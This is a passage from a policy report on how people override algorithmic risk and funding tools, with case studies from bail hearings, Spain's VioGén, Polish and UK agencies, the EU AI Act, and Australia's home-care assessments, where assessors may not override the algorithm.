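McLaughlin and Spiess tested their idea with 1,083 paid online participants, who each decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. The algorithm used the applicant's personality type, from A to E, but not the job. Either piece of information alone, used perfectly, gave the right answer 76 percent of the time.

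The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring a type if at least half of all its members were good. The "complementary" algorithm excluded engineers, because participants could assess them without help, and recommended hiring a type if at least half of its other members were good. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

| Algorithm | Advice for type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
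|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive with gaps | Reject | None | Hire | Hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary with gaps | Reject | None | Hire | Reject | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The complementary algorithm differed from the predictive one only in its advice on type E, but it raised the share of correct decisions by more than 5 percentage points. It told participants to reject type E engineers, who were all good. Participants often overrode that advice for engineers and used it for the other jobs, where they needed it. One of the designs with the most overrides therefore also produced the best decisions. A manager who chose the system with the fewest overrides would have picked the predictive algorithm, which was the worst of the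 four.

This is promising, but the approach would be harder to use in a court than in an online game. Participants in the game knew for certain that every engineer was good, and nobody would blame them for ignoring the algorithm. The complementary design relies on people overriding advice that is plainly wrong for the case at hand. If people are personally worse off for overriding, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier model, some will follow the bad advice. Others may see a few obvious mistakes and stop trusting the system altogether.

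The designers also knew exactly what participants knew and how good each applicant was. An agency would have to work out from past records where its staff tend to go wrong, and missing outcomes make that difficult. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training a model on people's mistakes rather than on outcomes alone, which assumes that people take advice mainly where they need it. They also suggest varying the recommendations at random to see which ones improve the results. This second method needs fewer assumptions, but officials might object to randomizing the advice they get about defendants.

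### Showing calibrated confidence

A system could show a probability instead of a recommendation or label. A calibrated probability matches what happens, so about 20 in 100 people given a 20 percent risk of missing court do miss it. A judge can combine the probability with facts that the system lacks. Knowing that a defendant has just found stable housing might reasonably change her mind if the risk is 27 percent, but not if it is 70 percent.

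Labels hide this difference and also separate people whose risk is nearly identical. In Kentucky, defendants with 5 points and those with 6 had almost the same predicted risk, but the first group was labeled "low" and the second "moderate". For people near that boundary, the "low" label raised the chance of avoiding money bail by about 10 percentage points after 2011. The judges were deciding real cases, and the recommendation was the same on both sides of the boundary, so this is good evidence that coarse labels distort decisions. It does not show that judges would have used a percentage well.

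Professionals may not use a percentage even when they have one. In the recorded meetings, the Douglas County caseworkers never discussed their chart of removal rates. An agency that wants staff to use probabilities probably has to tell them roughly what level of risk justifies each action.

A probability can also act as an implicit recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess extend their model to a doctor who sees a high risk score and fears the consequences of not ordering a test. She may order too many tests even though the system doesn't recommend any. Hiding scores close to the decision limit can reduce this distortion, but it also withholds information from people who would have used it well.

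Risk and confidence are also easy to confuse. A system may estimate a 20 percent risk from thousands of similar people or from a dozen, and the judge has more reason to rely on her own view when it is only a dozen. A display could add a range, such as "between 10 and 35 in 100", or say how many similar cases the estimate is based on. This would be especially useful if people are bad at noticing weak advice themselves, as Sele and Chugunova's experiment suggests.

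### Showing several options, or none

A system can show a prediction set, which lists every answer it cannot confidently rule out, instead of a single answer. Suppose a hospital tool gives each patient a probability for four possible diagnoses. Its designers take past patients whose diagnosis is known and look up the probability the tool gave to the correct one. If it was at least 0.15 for 90 percent of them, the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of 0.15 or more for each new patient. A patient with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a list of two diagnoses, while a clearer case gets only one.

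As long as new patients resemble the old ones, about 90 percent of the lists will contain the right diagnosis. A longer list means the tool is less sure, so the doctor doesn't have to interpret a percentage and can concentrate on choosing between the plausible answers. But the 90 percent is an average, and the lists may be less reliable for some groups of patients. The method also needs past cases with known answers, so a court that never learns what detained defendants would have done cannot apply it directly.

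If there are only two options, the set contains either one or both. A set of both is in effect no recommendation, so the hiring experiment comes close to testing this design with the versions of its algorithms that left gaps, where no recommendation was given. Adding gaps to the predictive algorithm raised correct decisions from 76.2 to 78.8 percent. Participants had been hiring too readily when the algorithm recommended it, and the gaps left them to rely on what they knew about the job. Adding the same gaps to the complementary algorithm did not help. Correct decisions fell slightly, from 81.6 to 80.1 percent, which could be due to chance. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that participants found this version too complicated.

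Gaps in the advice therefore seem most useful when it would otherwise lead people away from what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on advice when the system sometimes withheld it. The hiring experiment used online participants and two options, so it is only weak evidence about whether a doctor or probation officer would benefit from a list of three or four options.

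Prediction sets also change what counts as an override. If a tool suggests "moderate or high" supervision, an officer overrides it only by choosing a level outside that set. Override rates would therefore fall when an agency adopted this display, even if officers made the same decisions as before.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

A system can hide its output until the user has entered a provisional decision. She then has to think about the case before the output can influence her, and her own knowledge is less likely to be lost. The log would also record how often users change their minds after seeing the output, which took a randomised trial to estimate in Dane County.

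People may defend what they have already decided. The two Colorado trials, both with professionals, offer weak evidence of this danger, since the score seemed to matter less where teams formed a view before seeing it. But neither trial randomized that order.

Recording a first judgement might also increase the fear of blame. Suppose a judge enters "release", sees a recommendation to detain and keeps her decision. If the defendant then commits a crime, the log will show that she kept it despite the recommendation. If she switches to detention, nobody will know whether her first judgement was right. A court could reduce this pressure by using first judgements only for research and training, not for individual performance reviews.

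The effect of display order is easy to test. An office could show the algorithm's output immediately in a random half of cases, and only after a provisional decision in the other half. This would be more convincing than comparing two counties, especially if the office could also observe outcomes for the people in both groups.

### Adding explanations

An explanation can describe how the system works in general or what led to the output in one case, for example by listing the facts that raised the score. A user who sees that list can notice a wrong entry, or realise that the score already includes the missed court date that worries her. This ought to reduce the double-counting seen among probation officers and bail judges.

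The Dane County printout listed the criminal history and age behind its scores. Judges who received it did not make detectably better decisions. The trial tested the printout as a whole, so it cannot show whether the list of facts helped a little, did nothing or made harsh recommendations more persuasive. But it suggests that listing the inputs won't make up for a recommendation that is less accurate than the judges' own decisions.

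General explanations may be more useful when they state what the system leaves out. In the hiring experiment, the screen showed which personality types the algorithm recommended and reminded participants that they knew the job, while the algorithm had no information about it. This gave them a basis for deciding when to trust themselves, and their frequent overrides for engineers suggest that they understood it. But every participant with an algorithm saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. McLaughlin and Spiess also excluded about 35 percent of the people who began the survey because they failed at least one opening question about how the game worked, and a court can't exclude judges in this way.

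A similar reminder could have corrected the caseworkers in Douglas County who attributed high scores to criminal records, which the tool did not use. Unlike with their training, they would have seen the reminder when they needed it.

### One possible screen

A pretrial court could combine the better-supported choices as follows. The times are rough assumptions rather than measurements.

| Step | What the judge sees or does | Extra time |
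|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the case and selects a provisional decision | 10 seconds |
| 2 | Sees the estimated risk in words, such as "about 12 in 100 people with similar records missed a court date", with a range | 10 seconds |
| 3 | Sees one line on what the estimate includes and one on what it omits | 10 seconds |
| 4 | Sees a recommendation, or the words "no recommendation in this case" | 5 seconds |
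| 5 | Enters a final decision and picks a short reason, whether or not she agrees | 15 seconds |

The system would make a recommendation only where the court's records suggest that judges often make mistakes. In New York City, for example, it could recommend release for people with perfect scores who face violent felony charges, since judges often refuse them release on recognizance. This could correct a likely mistake and give judges some protection from blame. In borderline cases, the system would show the estimate without a recommendation. Asking for a reason every time makes agreeing as much work as disagreeing.

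The steps add 50 seconds to each hearing, which is about a fifth more time for a four-minute hearing and an extra 25 minutes for a judge with 30 hearings in a shift. Courts with heavy caseloads may refuse, or judges may click through the first step without thinking. Asking for a provisional decision in a random fifth of cases would cut the average to 42 seconds and still let the court estimate how often the system changes judges' minds. Dropping the reason when a judge agrees would save more time, but it would again give judges an incentive to agree.

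None of the trials described here tested this combination, and its parts could interfere with one another. For example, a judge who has just committed to a decision may pay less attention to the risk estimate. The override rate would also need a new denominator, because a judge cannot override a system that has made no recommendation.

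## Spain, Poland, the United Kingdom and the EU AI Act: a right to override in form and in use

Staff can have a formal right to reject a computer's output and still find it much easier to agree. Police officers in Spain, employment-office clerks in Poland and immigration officials in the United Kingdom have all worked with systems like this. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override many high-risk systems, so it matters how often they do and what a low override rate means.

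### Spain's VioGén score

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man accused of violence against his current or former partner will attack her again. By January 2025, they had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the interior ministry's order setting out the current procedure, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

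When a woman reports an attack, an officer investigates and fills in a form. The version described in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) had 35 indicators, such as threats, weapons and the man's criminal record. The system adds up the weights of the indicators present and converts the total to a risk level. In an earlier version, a total above 21.886 meant medium risk and one above 34.715 meant high risk. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that the psychologist who had long run the system declined to disclose the exact formula.

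The risk level determines how the police protect the woman. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a Spanish handbook on the system from about 2018, lists the compulsory measures. At low risk, police phone her occasionally. At medium risk, they also make random checks on her home and workplace, and at extreme risk they guard her permanently.

VioGén has a write-over design. At the end of each assessment, the officer sees a summary of his answers and is asked whether he agrees with the risk level. According to the handbook, an officer who disagrees can assign the level he thinks appropriate and give his reasons.

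The handbook mentions no limit on the direction of the change, but Eticas reports that officers could only raise the level. The two accounts describe different versions of the form, so the rule may have changed in 2019, or the handbook may have left it out. The ministry's 2025 order lets officers modify the result when they have information that justifies it, and gives them the final decision under the protocol's rules. That wording would allow officers to lower the level, but it doesn't rule out a narrower limit in practice.

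If officers can only raise a woman's risk level, they can correct an underestimate but not an overestimate. This may be a sensible precaution, since a woman can be killed if police miss the danger she is in. But police have limited time, and an officer who cannot lower one woman's level may have less time for another who needs it more.

An upward-only rule also encourages a write-around, because an officer who thinks a level is too high could mark a doubtful indicator as absent or unknown. The 2025 order allows officers to complete the first form as often as necessary before they send the case to court, and treats the last version as definitive. Officers need this freedom because new facts emerge during an investigation, but it makes an honest update hard to tell from a change made to reach a preferred level.

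### One old figure for agreement

The figure usually cited for VioGén is that officers keep the computed level in 95 percent of cases. The handbook, Eticas and AlgorithmWatch all take it from 2014 research. The ministry introduced new forms in 2016 and 2019 and a new platform, VioGén-2, in 2025, so the figure is a single measurement of a tool that police no longer use. It doesn't show how often officers override the current one.

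Eticas also writes at one point that 95 percent of officers left the score unchanged, which is a different claim. If 95 percent of *cases* kept their level, every officer might have changed one case in 20, or a few officers might have made all the changes.

An average over all assessments can also hide how often officers override the most important ones. Police reassess each active case at fixed intervals, and in one validation study described in the handbook, 82.5 percent of these follow-ups involved no new incident. Suppose that four in five assessments are follow-ups and that officers accept 99 percent of those. An overall agreement rate of 95 percent would then mean that they override 21 percent of first assessments, which decide a woman's initial protection.

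### What it costs an officer to disagree

Writing a reason takes a little time, but raising a woman's risk level may create more work afterwards. Each level triggers compulsory measures, so an officer who moves her from low to medium commits the police to patrols and interviews. According to Eticas, the designers set the thresholds partly to match the number of cases at each level to the available resources. Officers who often raised the level would upset that balance. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, although it had no data on how this affected women.

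In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid low risk. Police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her, The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes another such death.

These cases show how much harm a missed override can do, but not how often officers should have overridden the score. Even a useful score will put many eventual victims at the lower levels, because most women are there. In 2021, the two lowest levels held 87 percent of active cases. Even if women at the higher levels were five times as likely to be killed, 57 percent of the victims would come from those two levels.

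The ministry has since abolished the lowest level, "unappreciated" risk, partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. All cases now start at low risk or above. VioGén remains in use, and in June 2026 the ministry agreed to add units from the Balearic Islands to it, according to the *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad del Ministerio del Interior* (2026), published in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado.

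### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a 24-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could receive, and people in the third profile could join far fewer programmes. The computer assigned the profile, but the clerk who had interviewed the person could change it.

Clerks overrode the computer's decision in 0.58 percent of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Panoptykon attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

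Clerks who judged each case independently would be unlikely to agree with the computer so often. In Dane County, judges who had not seen the pretrial tool's recommendation made decisions that differed from it in 30 percent of cases. But the Polish clerks entered the answers the computer used to work out the profile, so the profile already reflected some of their judgement. They could also have adjusted borderline answers to get the profile they wanted.

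Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, determined which personal data the offices collected. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a clerk who changes six profiles in a thousand exercises real control. The government ended the scheme in 2019.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should deal with and what they should do next. The tool was in use in 2024, when the campaign group Privacy International publicised documents about it that the group had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted one. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based way of organising work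 and said that a person remained responsible for each decision.

Suppose an official handles 40 cases a day and needs four minutes to explain each disagreement with a recommendation. If she disagrees with 10 percent of the recommendations, she spends 16 minutes a day on explanations. At 30 percent she spends 48 minutes, while a colleague who accepts every recommendation spends none. A manager who compares only the number of completed cases will think the colleague is more productive.

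The documents do not include a measured override rate, so it isn't known how much the rule discourages disagreement. The Home Office could find out by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, accepted as well as rejected.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A low override rate could mean that the tool is accurate, that staff defer to it, or that they notice its mistakes but find disagreement too costly. In this invented example, staff override 50 of 1,000 recommendations in each of three offices:

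| Office | Wrong recommendations | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Deferential staff | 200 | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| Costly disagreement | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

In the third office, staff recognise 150 of the 200 wrong recommendations but report only the 50 most serious. All three offices have an override rate of 5 percent, so a manager who sees only that rate can't tell them apart, even though each needs a different response. The first office can keep its system as it is. The second has to improve how staff check recommendations or replace the tool, and the third can start by making it easier for staff to disagree.

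An agency could find out which office it resembles by checking a sample of recommendations against the facts and making overriding easier in a random share of cases. If staff reject many more wrong recommendations in those cases, the difficulty of overriding was probably holding them back. If they reject no more, and the tool is often wrong, they are probably deferring to it or lack the information to correct it.

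Agencies can also test deference on practice cases with known answers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when the suggestions were wrong. This is much stronger evidence of automation bias than a low override rate, because the researchers knew the right answers.

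Spanish officers may be delegating their judgement to VioGén, as Eticas concludes from the 95 percent figure, but the figure also fits the other two explanations. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is deciding by itself and design its safeguards accordingly. An agency can do this without first working out why staff agree with the system so often.

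### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a police force. For high-risk systems, three of the Act's articles are directly relevant to overrides.

| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor its operation | For most systems, it does not list overrides or the reasons for them among the events to record |
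| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it | It sets no minimum override rate and does not forbid a system that makes rejecting harder than accepting |
| 26 | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | It does not require proof that these people improve decisions |

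An agency could therefore keep a log of every score without recording whether staff followed it. The Act doesn't directly require the log to include overrides, though one could argue that they belong there because they are relevant to monitoring. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, the Act does require the log to identify the people who verified a match.

Six months may also be too short for an agency to learn from its log. Allegheny County's tool predicted events over two years, so a county that deleted its records after six months could not compare overrides with those events. Six months is the minimum, though other laws may require longer or shorter storage.

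The duty on automation bias is also modest. The system must enable people to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. Article 26 goes further by requiring that overseers have authority. A clerk who expected trouble from her supervisor for changing a profile would arguably lack that authority, even with a working override button.

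None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as policing, migration and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Of the three systems described here, only VioGén could come under these duties, since Poland has ended its profiling and the Act does not bind the Home Office. The list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but VioGén is a borderline case under the Act's definition of AI. That definition covers some systems that never adapt after launch, but may exclude simple formulas with fixed rules. VioGén's formula is fixed, and the ministry stresses in its 2025 order that the system does not learn from its results or change its own thresholds, but researchers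 derived many of the formula's weights from data.

### Ben Green's critique

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that people usually can't catch a system's mistakes, although laws like these assume they can. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

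He finds faults in each approach. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Discretion helps only if people override the algorithm in the right cases, but in the research he reviews they often reject good advice and accept bad advice. The policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it. They suggest explanations and training, but explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias can persist despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

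Green's second claim is that these policies make bad tools easier to adopt. A government can praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer concerns about errors by pointing to the staff who check it. If something goes wrong, it can blame the person who failed to intervene. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the police leaders and companies that had put such a system into use were mainly responsible.

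He finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about using the COMPAS risk score in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score because they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is only worth using if it changes some sentences, and in that case the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

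VioGén partly fits this description. The ministry makes officers responsible for the final decision and stresses that accuracy depends on the information they enter, but it has not disclosed the formula they are supposed to check. According to the BBC, it also did not approve Eticas' 2018 offer of a free, confidential internal audit. But the ministry has revised the tool several times and its researchers have published validation studies, so it has not relied on officers' judgement alone.

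### Green's alternative

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual decision to the decision to adopt a tool. He calls this institutional oversight. An agency would first publish a written case for using the algorithm, in which it answers these questions:

1. Does the use violate fundamental rights? If so, the agency should not adopt it, however accurate it is.
2. How much does the decision depend on individual judgement, and how trustworthy is the algorithm? If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work. In other cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
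3. Can staff oversee it? The agency should test this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the proposal. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would continue to monitor how staff used the tool, including by tracking overrides.

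The AI Act does some of what Green proposes. It bans certain uses and requires checks before a high-risk system enters service. But Article 14 requires a design that enables people to oversee the system, whereas Green would require experimental evidence that they oversee it well. He would also require public approval for each tool.

### How far the critique holds

The bail evidence supports Green's first claim, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm would have. The child-protection evidence is more favourable to people. Green himself notes that Allegheny County's staff caught many wrong scores, and in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, teams with a score seemed to do at least as well as the algorithm would have alone. Human oversight seems to work in some settings, particularly where staff have useful information that the tool lacks. This is compatible with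 Green's proposal, because he wants agencies to run trials like Colorado's before they adopt a tool.

A better reply to Green is that approval before launch can't replace a person who can stop a particular mistake. An experiment with correct data would not have exposed the database fault in Allegheny County, and a council could have approved the tool in good faith. Staff did not discover the fault either, which supports Green's call for institutional monitoring, but they could still investigate families whose scores were too low.

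Because Green does not propose abolishing overrides, much of the remaining dispute is about what an agency should do when the evidence is missing. His default is that the agency should not use the algorithm until someone shows that it helps. This is reasonable if people already decide tolerably well without it, but less attractive if they decide poorly, because waiting also leaves some people unprotected.

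In the case of VioGén, Eticas cites researchers who say that legal, ethical and social objections rule out a control group to measure the system's effect. A strict demand for a field trial might have kept the tool out of use indefinitely. But Green's experiments would not have to put anyone at risk. Police could give officers past cases with altered scores and see which scores they correct. They could also vary the wording of the screen where officers agree with the score, while a supervisor checks every case in the test.

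## Australia's home-care assessments: an algorithm assessors may not override

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government funding each older person in Australia can receive for ongoing care at home. The assessor who interviews the person may not change the result, which is the opposite of the approach in the EU's AI Act.

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for services such as physiotherapy, cleaning and meal preparation. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

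### From answers to a funding level

An assessor enters facts about the person in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Depending on the answers, the assessor may also use one or more of 11 clinically validated questionnaires. The algorithm then assigns the person one of eight Support at Home levels, places them in a separate scheme for more basic help, or classifies them as ineligible.

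Officials explain the calculation in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and guidance that the department released under freedom-of-information law. It has three layers:

1. What the person can do without help.
2. How well the person's current help meets the remaining needs.
3. "Compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

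Suppose Joan, a widow of 84, can dress herself but can't shop or shower safely. Her daughter does the shopping, but nobody helps her shower. She has a second illness that complicates her care. The algorithm combines these facts and puts her at level 3. The assessor, who watched Joan struggle to get out of a chair, thinks she needs level 4.

When the programme began, level 3 was worth about A$22,000 a year and level 4 about A$29,700. If the assessor is right, the error costs Joan about A$7,700 a year. At A$100 an hour, that would buy an hour and a half of help each week. The gap was much wider at the top of the scale, with level 8 worth about A$20,000 a year more than level 7.

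A second algorithm decides each person's priority, which affects how soon the funding arrives. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. HeadTopics reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for funding. That figure does not measure how many of them had the wrong priority, because many people in the queue are very ill and the queue's length also depends on how many packages the government funds.

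### How assessors lost the override

The department began a three-month trial of the IAT in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, mainly to develop the classification. It had not yet decided whether a person would keep the final say over funding. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data for the department, understood that further testing would inform that choice.

Taylor Fry advised running such a classification for a time before letting it determine anyone's funding. It judged the data mainly as a basis for an algorithm that would work alongside human funding assessments. It did not review the modelling, and its remit did not include whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

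The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government chose to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. The change took effect with the new programme on 1 November 2025. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that assessors had been told they could exercise clinical judgement over the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the working group that helped design the IAT, called the final system a betrayal of what the group had intended.

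Department officials were still drafting the instructions in the weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025, a senior official circulated an agreed summary of the law. Under that summary, "assessment delegates", who hold the legal power to approve services, would decide each person's level but would have to follow criteria in the rules. Five days later, another official warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of this exchange, but the issue was probably whether anyone had the legal power to depart from the algorithm's result.

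On 31 October, the day before the launch, the department published a new manual that set these limits:

| What the assessor wants to recommend | Override allowed? |
|---|---|
| A short-term pathway: restorative, end-of-life or transition care | Yes |
| Residential care | Yes, unless she also recommends ongoing home support |
| A different level of ongoing home support, such as 4 instead of 3 | No |

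Officials described this as a clarification and still called the algorithm's output a recommendation. But according to their talking points, an assessor who recommends ongoing home support must accept the result. The officials made no exception for First Nations people, although they advised assessors to consider the culturally appropriate questionnaires in the IAT.

### Override records used to correct staff

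The software still prompted anyone who overrode a result to give a reason. From 1 November, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor overrides regularly and, through its contract management, raise any that broke the guidance with the organisations that employ assessors. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted.

This plan implies that an assessor could still press the button to change a home-support level, although the law and her employer prohibited it. If Joan's assessor moved her from level 3 to level 4, the log entry would look much like a federal probation officer's override. But because the assessor has no authority to make the change, the department would treat the entry as her mistake, not as possible evidence that the algorithm was wrong.

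That makes it harder to find faults in the algorithm. Suppose assessors disagree with 600 of 10,000 home-support results, and 200 of those concern people with the same fast-progressing disease. If assessors could record each disagreement, an analyst would notice the cluster and could have specialists reassess those 200 people. The specialists might find that the algorithm gives the disease too little weight, or that assessors overestimate how much help these people need. Hospitals have found faulty alert rules by reading comments in which doctors and pharmacists disagreed with the alerts.

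Under the Australian rule, nearly all of the 600 cases would appear in the log as agreement. A few assessors might override the algorithm anyway, and their employers would find out. Over time, the number of forbidden overrides would probably fall towards zero. A contract manager could count that as success even if the algorithm made as many errors as before.

The department said it would monitor the algorithm's outcomes, update the algorithm and welcome feedback. Outcome data can show, for example, that fewer people than expected reach level 6, but not which people at level 5 seemed wrongly placed to an assessor who had visited them at home.

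The department could have collected this information without giving up uniform funding. Joan's assessor could accept level 3 and record that she would have chosen level 4, and why. Joan's funding would stay the same. Investigators could use these entries to decide where to look first, though the entries would not prove that the algorithm was wrong, since an assessor who doesn't have to pay for the care may tend to be generous.

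### The government's case

The main argument for a fixed result is equal treatment. The department wants people with similar characteristics and needs to receive the same funding, whoever assesses them. It also says assessors still use clinical judgement to interview people, choose questionnaires and complete the form, and then work with the person on a support plan.

A further argument is that the Aged Care Act 2024 requires classification decisions to follow the criteria in the rules. The department reads section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 as allowing only the ongoing level that the IAT produces. On that reading, an assessor who prefers another level would be asking the delegate to make a decision that the law does not permit.

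The department also argues that aged-care money is limited and that standard assessments share it out consistently and fairly, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). At launch, each level was worth on average about A$9,600 a year more than the one below it. If assessors raised one in ten of the 390,000 people by one level, the cost would be about A$370 million a year, enough to fund more than 12,000 new packages at level 4, which many people are waiting for.

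The research on probation and bail gives the equal-treatment argument some support. Federal probation officers and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study made predictions less accurate when they departed from a tool. Assessors with an override might do the same, and might give more funding to people whose families argue well. However, a consistent algorithm can still be wrong, and one that gives too little weight to a disease will underfund everyone who has it.

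Researchers could judge the probation and bail tools by comparing their scores with arrests and missed court dates. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies have measured how well integrated assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. The article also argues that errors in the 11 questionnaires compound when the IAT combines them. They can, but independent errors can also partly cancel out, so the number of questionnaires is weak evidence that the levels are unreliable.

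The legal argument explains why Joan's assessor can't choose level 4, but it is weaker as a defence of the policy because the government wrote the rules and could change them.

It is also unclear how far money was the constraint. HeadTopics reports that the MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among providers. If he is right, higher levels might not have bought people much more care that year, but they would have added to costs once providers had the capacity.

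The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has also attributed wrong results to the answers assessors enter. Some errors must arise this way, because even a sound formula gives a wrong level if someone enters a wrong fact, but finding out how many would require checking a sample of cases. Ben Green warned that agencies would blame staff for failing to override a bad result, but Australia's assessors can be blamed even though they had no power to override it.

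### Corrections, reviews and escalation

Someone who thinks a level is wrong has these main options:

| Route | Who starts it | Time limit | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Assessment delegate | 42 days after the decision | A mistake in the assessment |
| Review | The older person or a registered supporter, in writing | 28 days after receiving the decision | A decision the person disputes |
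| Escalation | Assessor, who refers the case to the department | Not stated in published accounts | Complex or exceptional cases |

Correcting the record would help Joan if the assessor had wrongly entered that she could shower alone. But if every answer is accurate and the algorithm still underrates her needs, there is no error to correct, though the assessor could change a true answer to obtain a higher level.

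A review has a similar weakness. The department's reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules as the delegate, so they can correct a wrong fact more easily than a poor result based on correct facts. Joan may also not know that her assessor disagreed with the level, which would be her best reason to ask for a review.

Starting again with a new assessment can be slow. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

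The escalation route is the closest thing to an override because it begins with the assessor's professional opinion. Reports differ on when it was announced. HelloCare was already criticising an escalation pathway as a modest administrative fix in June 2026, but UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of a Guardian story, dates the announcement to July. Social Mag reports that the government announced a new route for closer review on 16 October, and EconoTimes reports that a route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. The government probably announced a narrow pathway in mid-2026 and another in October.

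Either version leaves the decision with the department. An assessor who wants to move Joan up one level would have to show that her case is complex or exceptional, and it may be neither. If the algorithm slightly underrates thousands of ordinary cases, few of them will qualify for referral. The department could still use the referrals to help find faults in the algorithm if it recorded the reasons for them and looked for patterns.

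### Few complaints and many successful reviews

Politicians and campaigners have disagreed about how often the algorithm goes wrong. In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). According to news summaries in Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the minister insisted in March that complaints were minimal. The April summaries mention a surge in complaints and hundreds of older people who said the new tool had downgraded them.

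Figures from Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, help to explain how both sides could be right. They give the outcomes of reviews:

| Outcome | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision upheld | 92 | 17% |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |
| Total | 541 | 100% |

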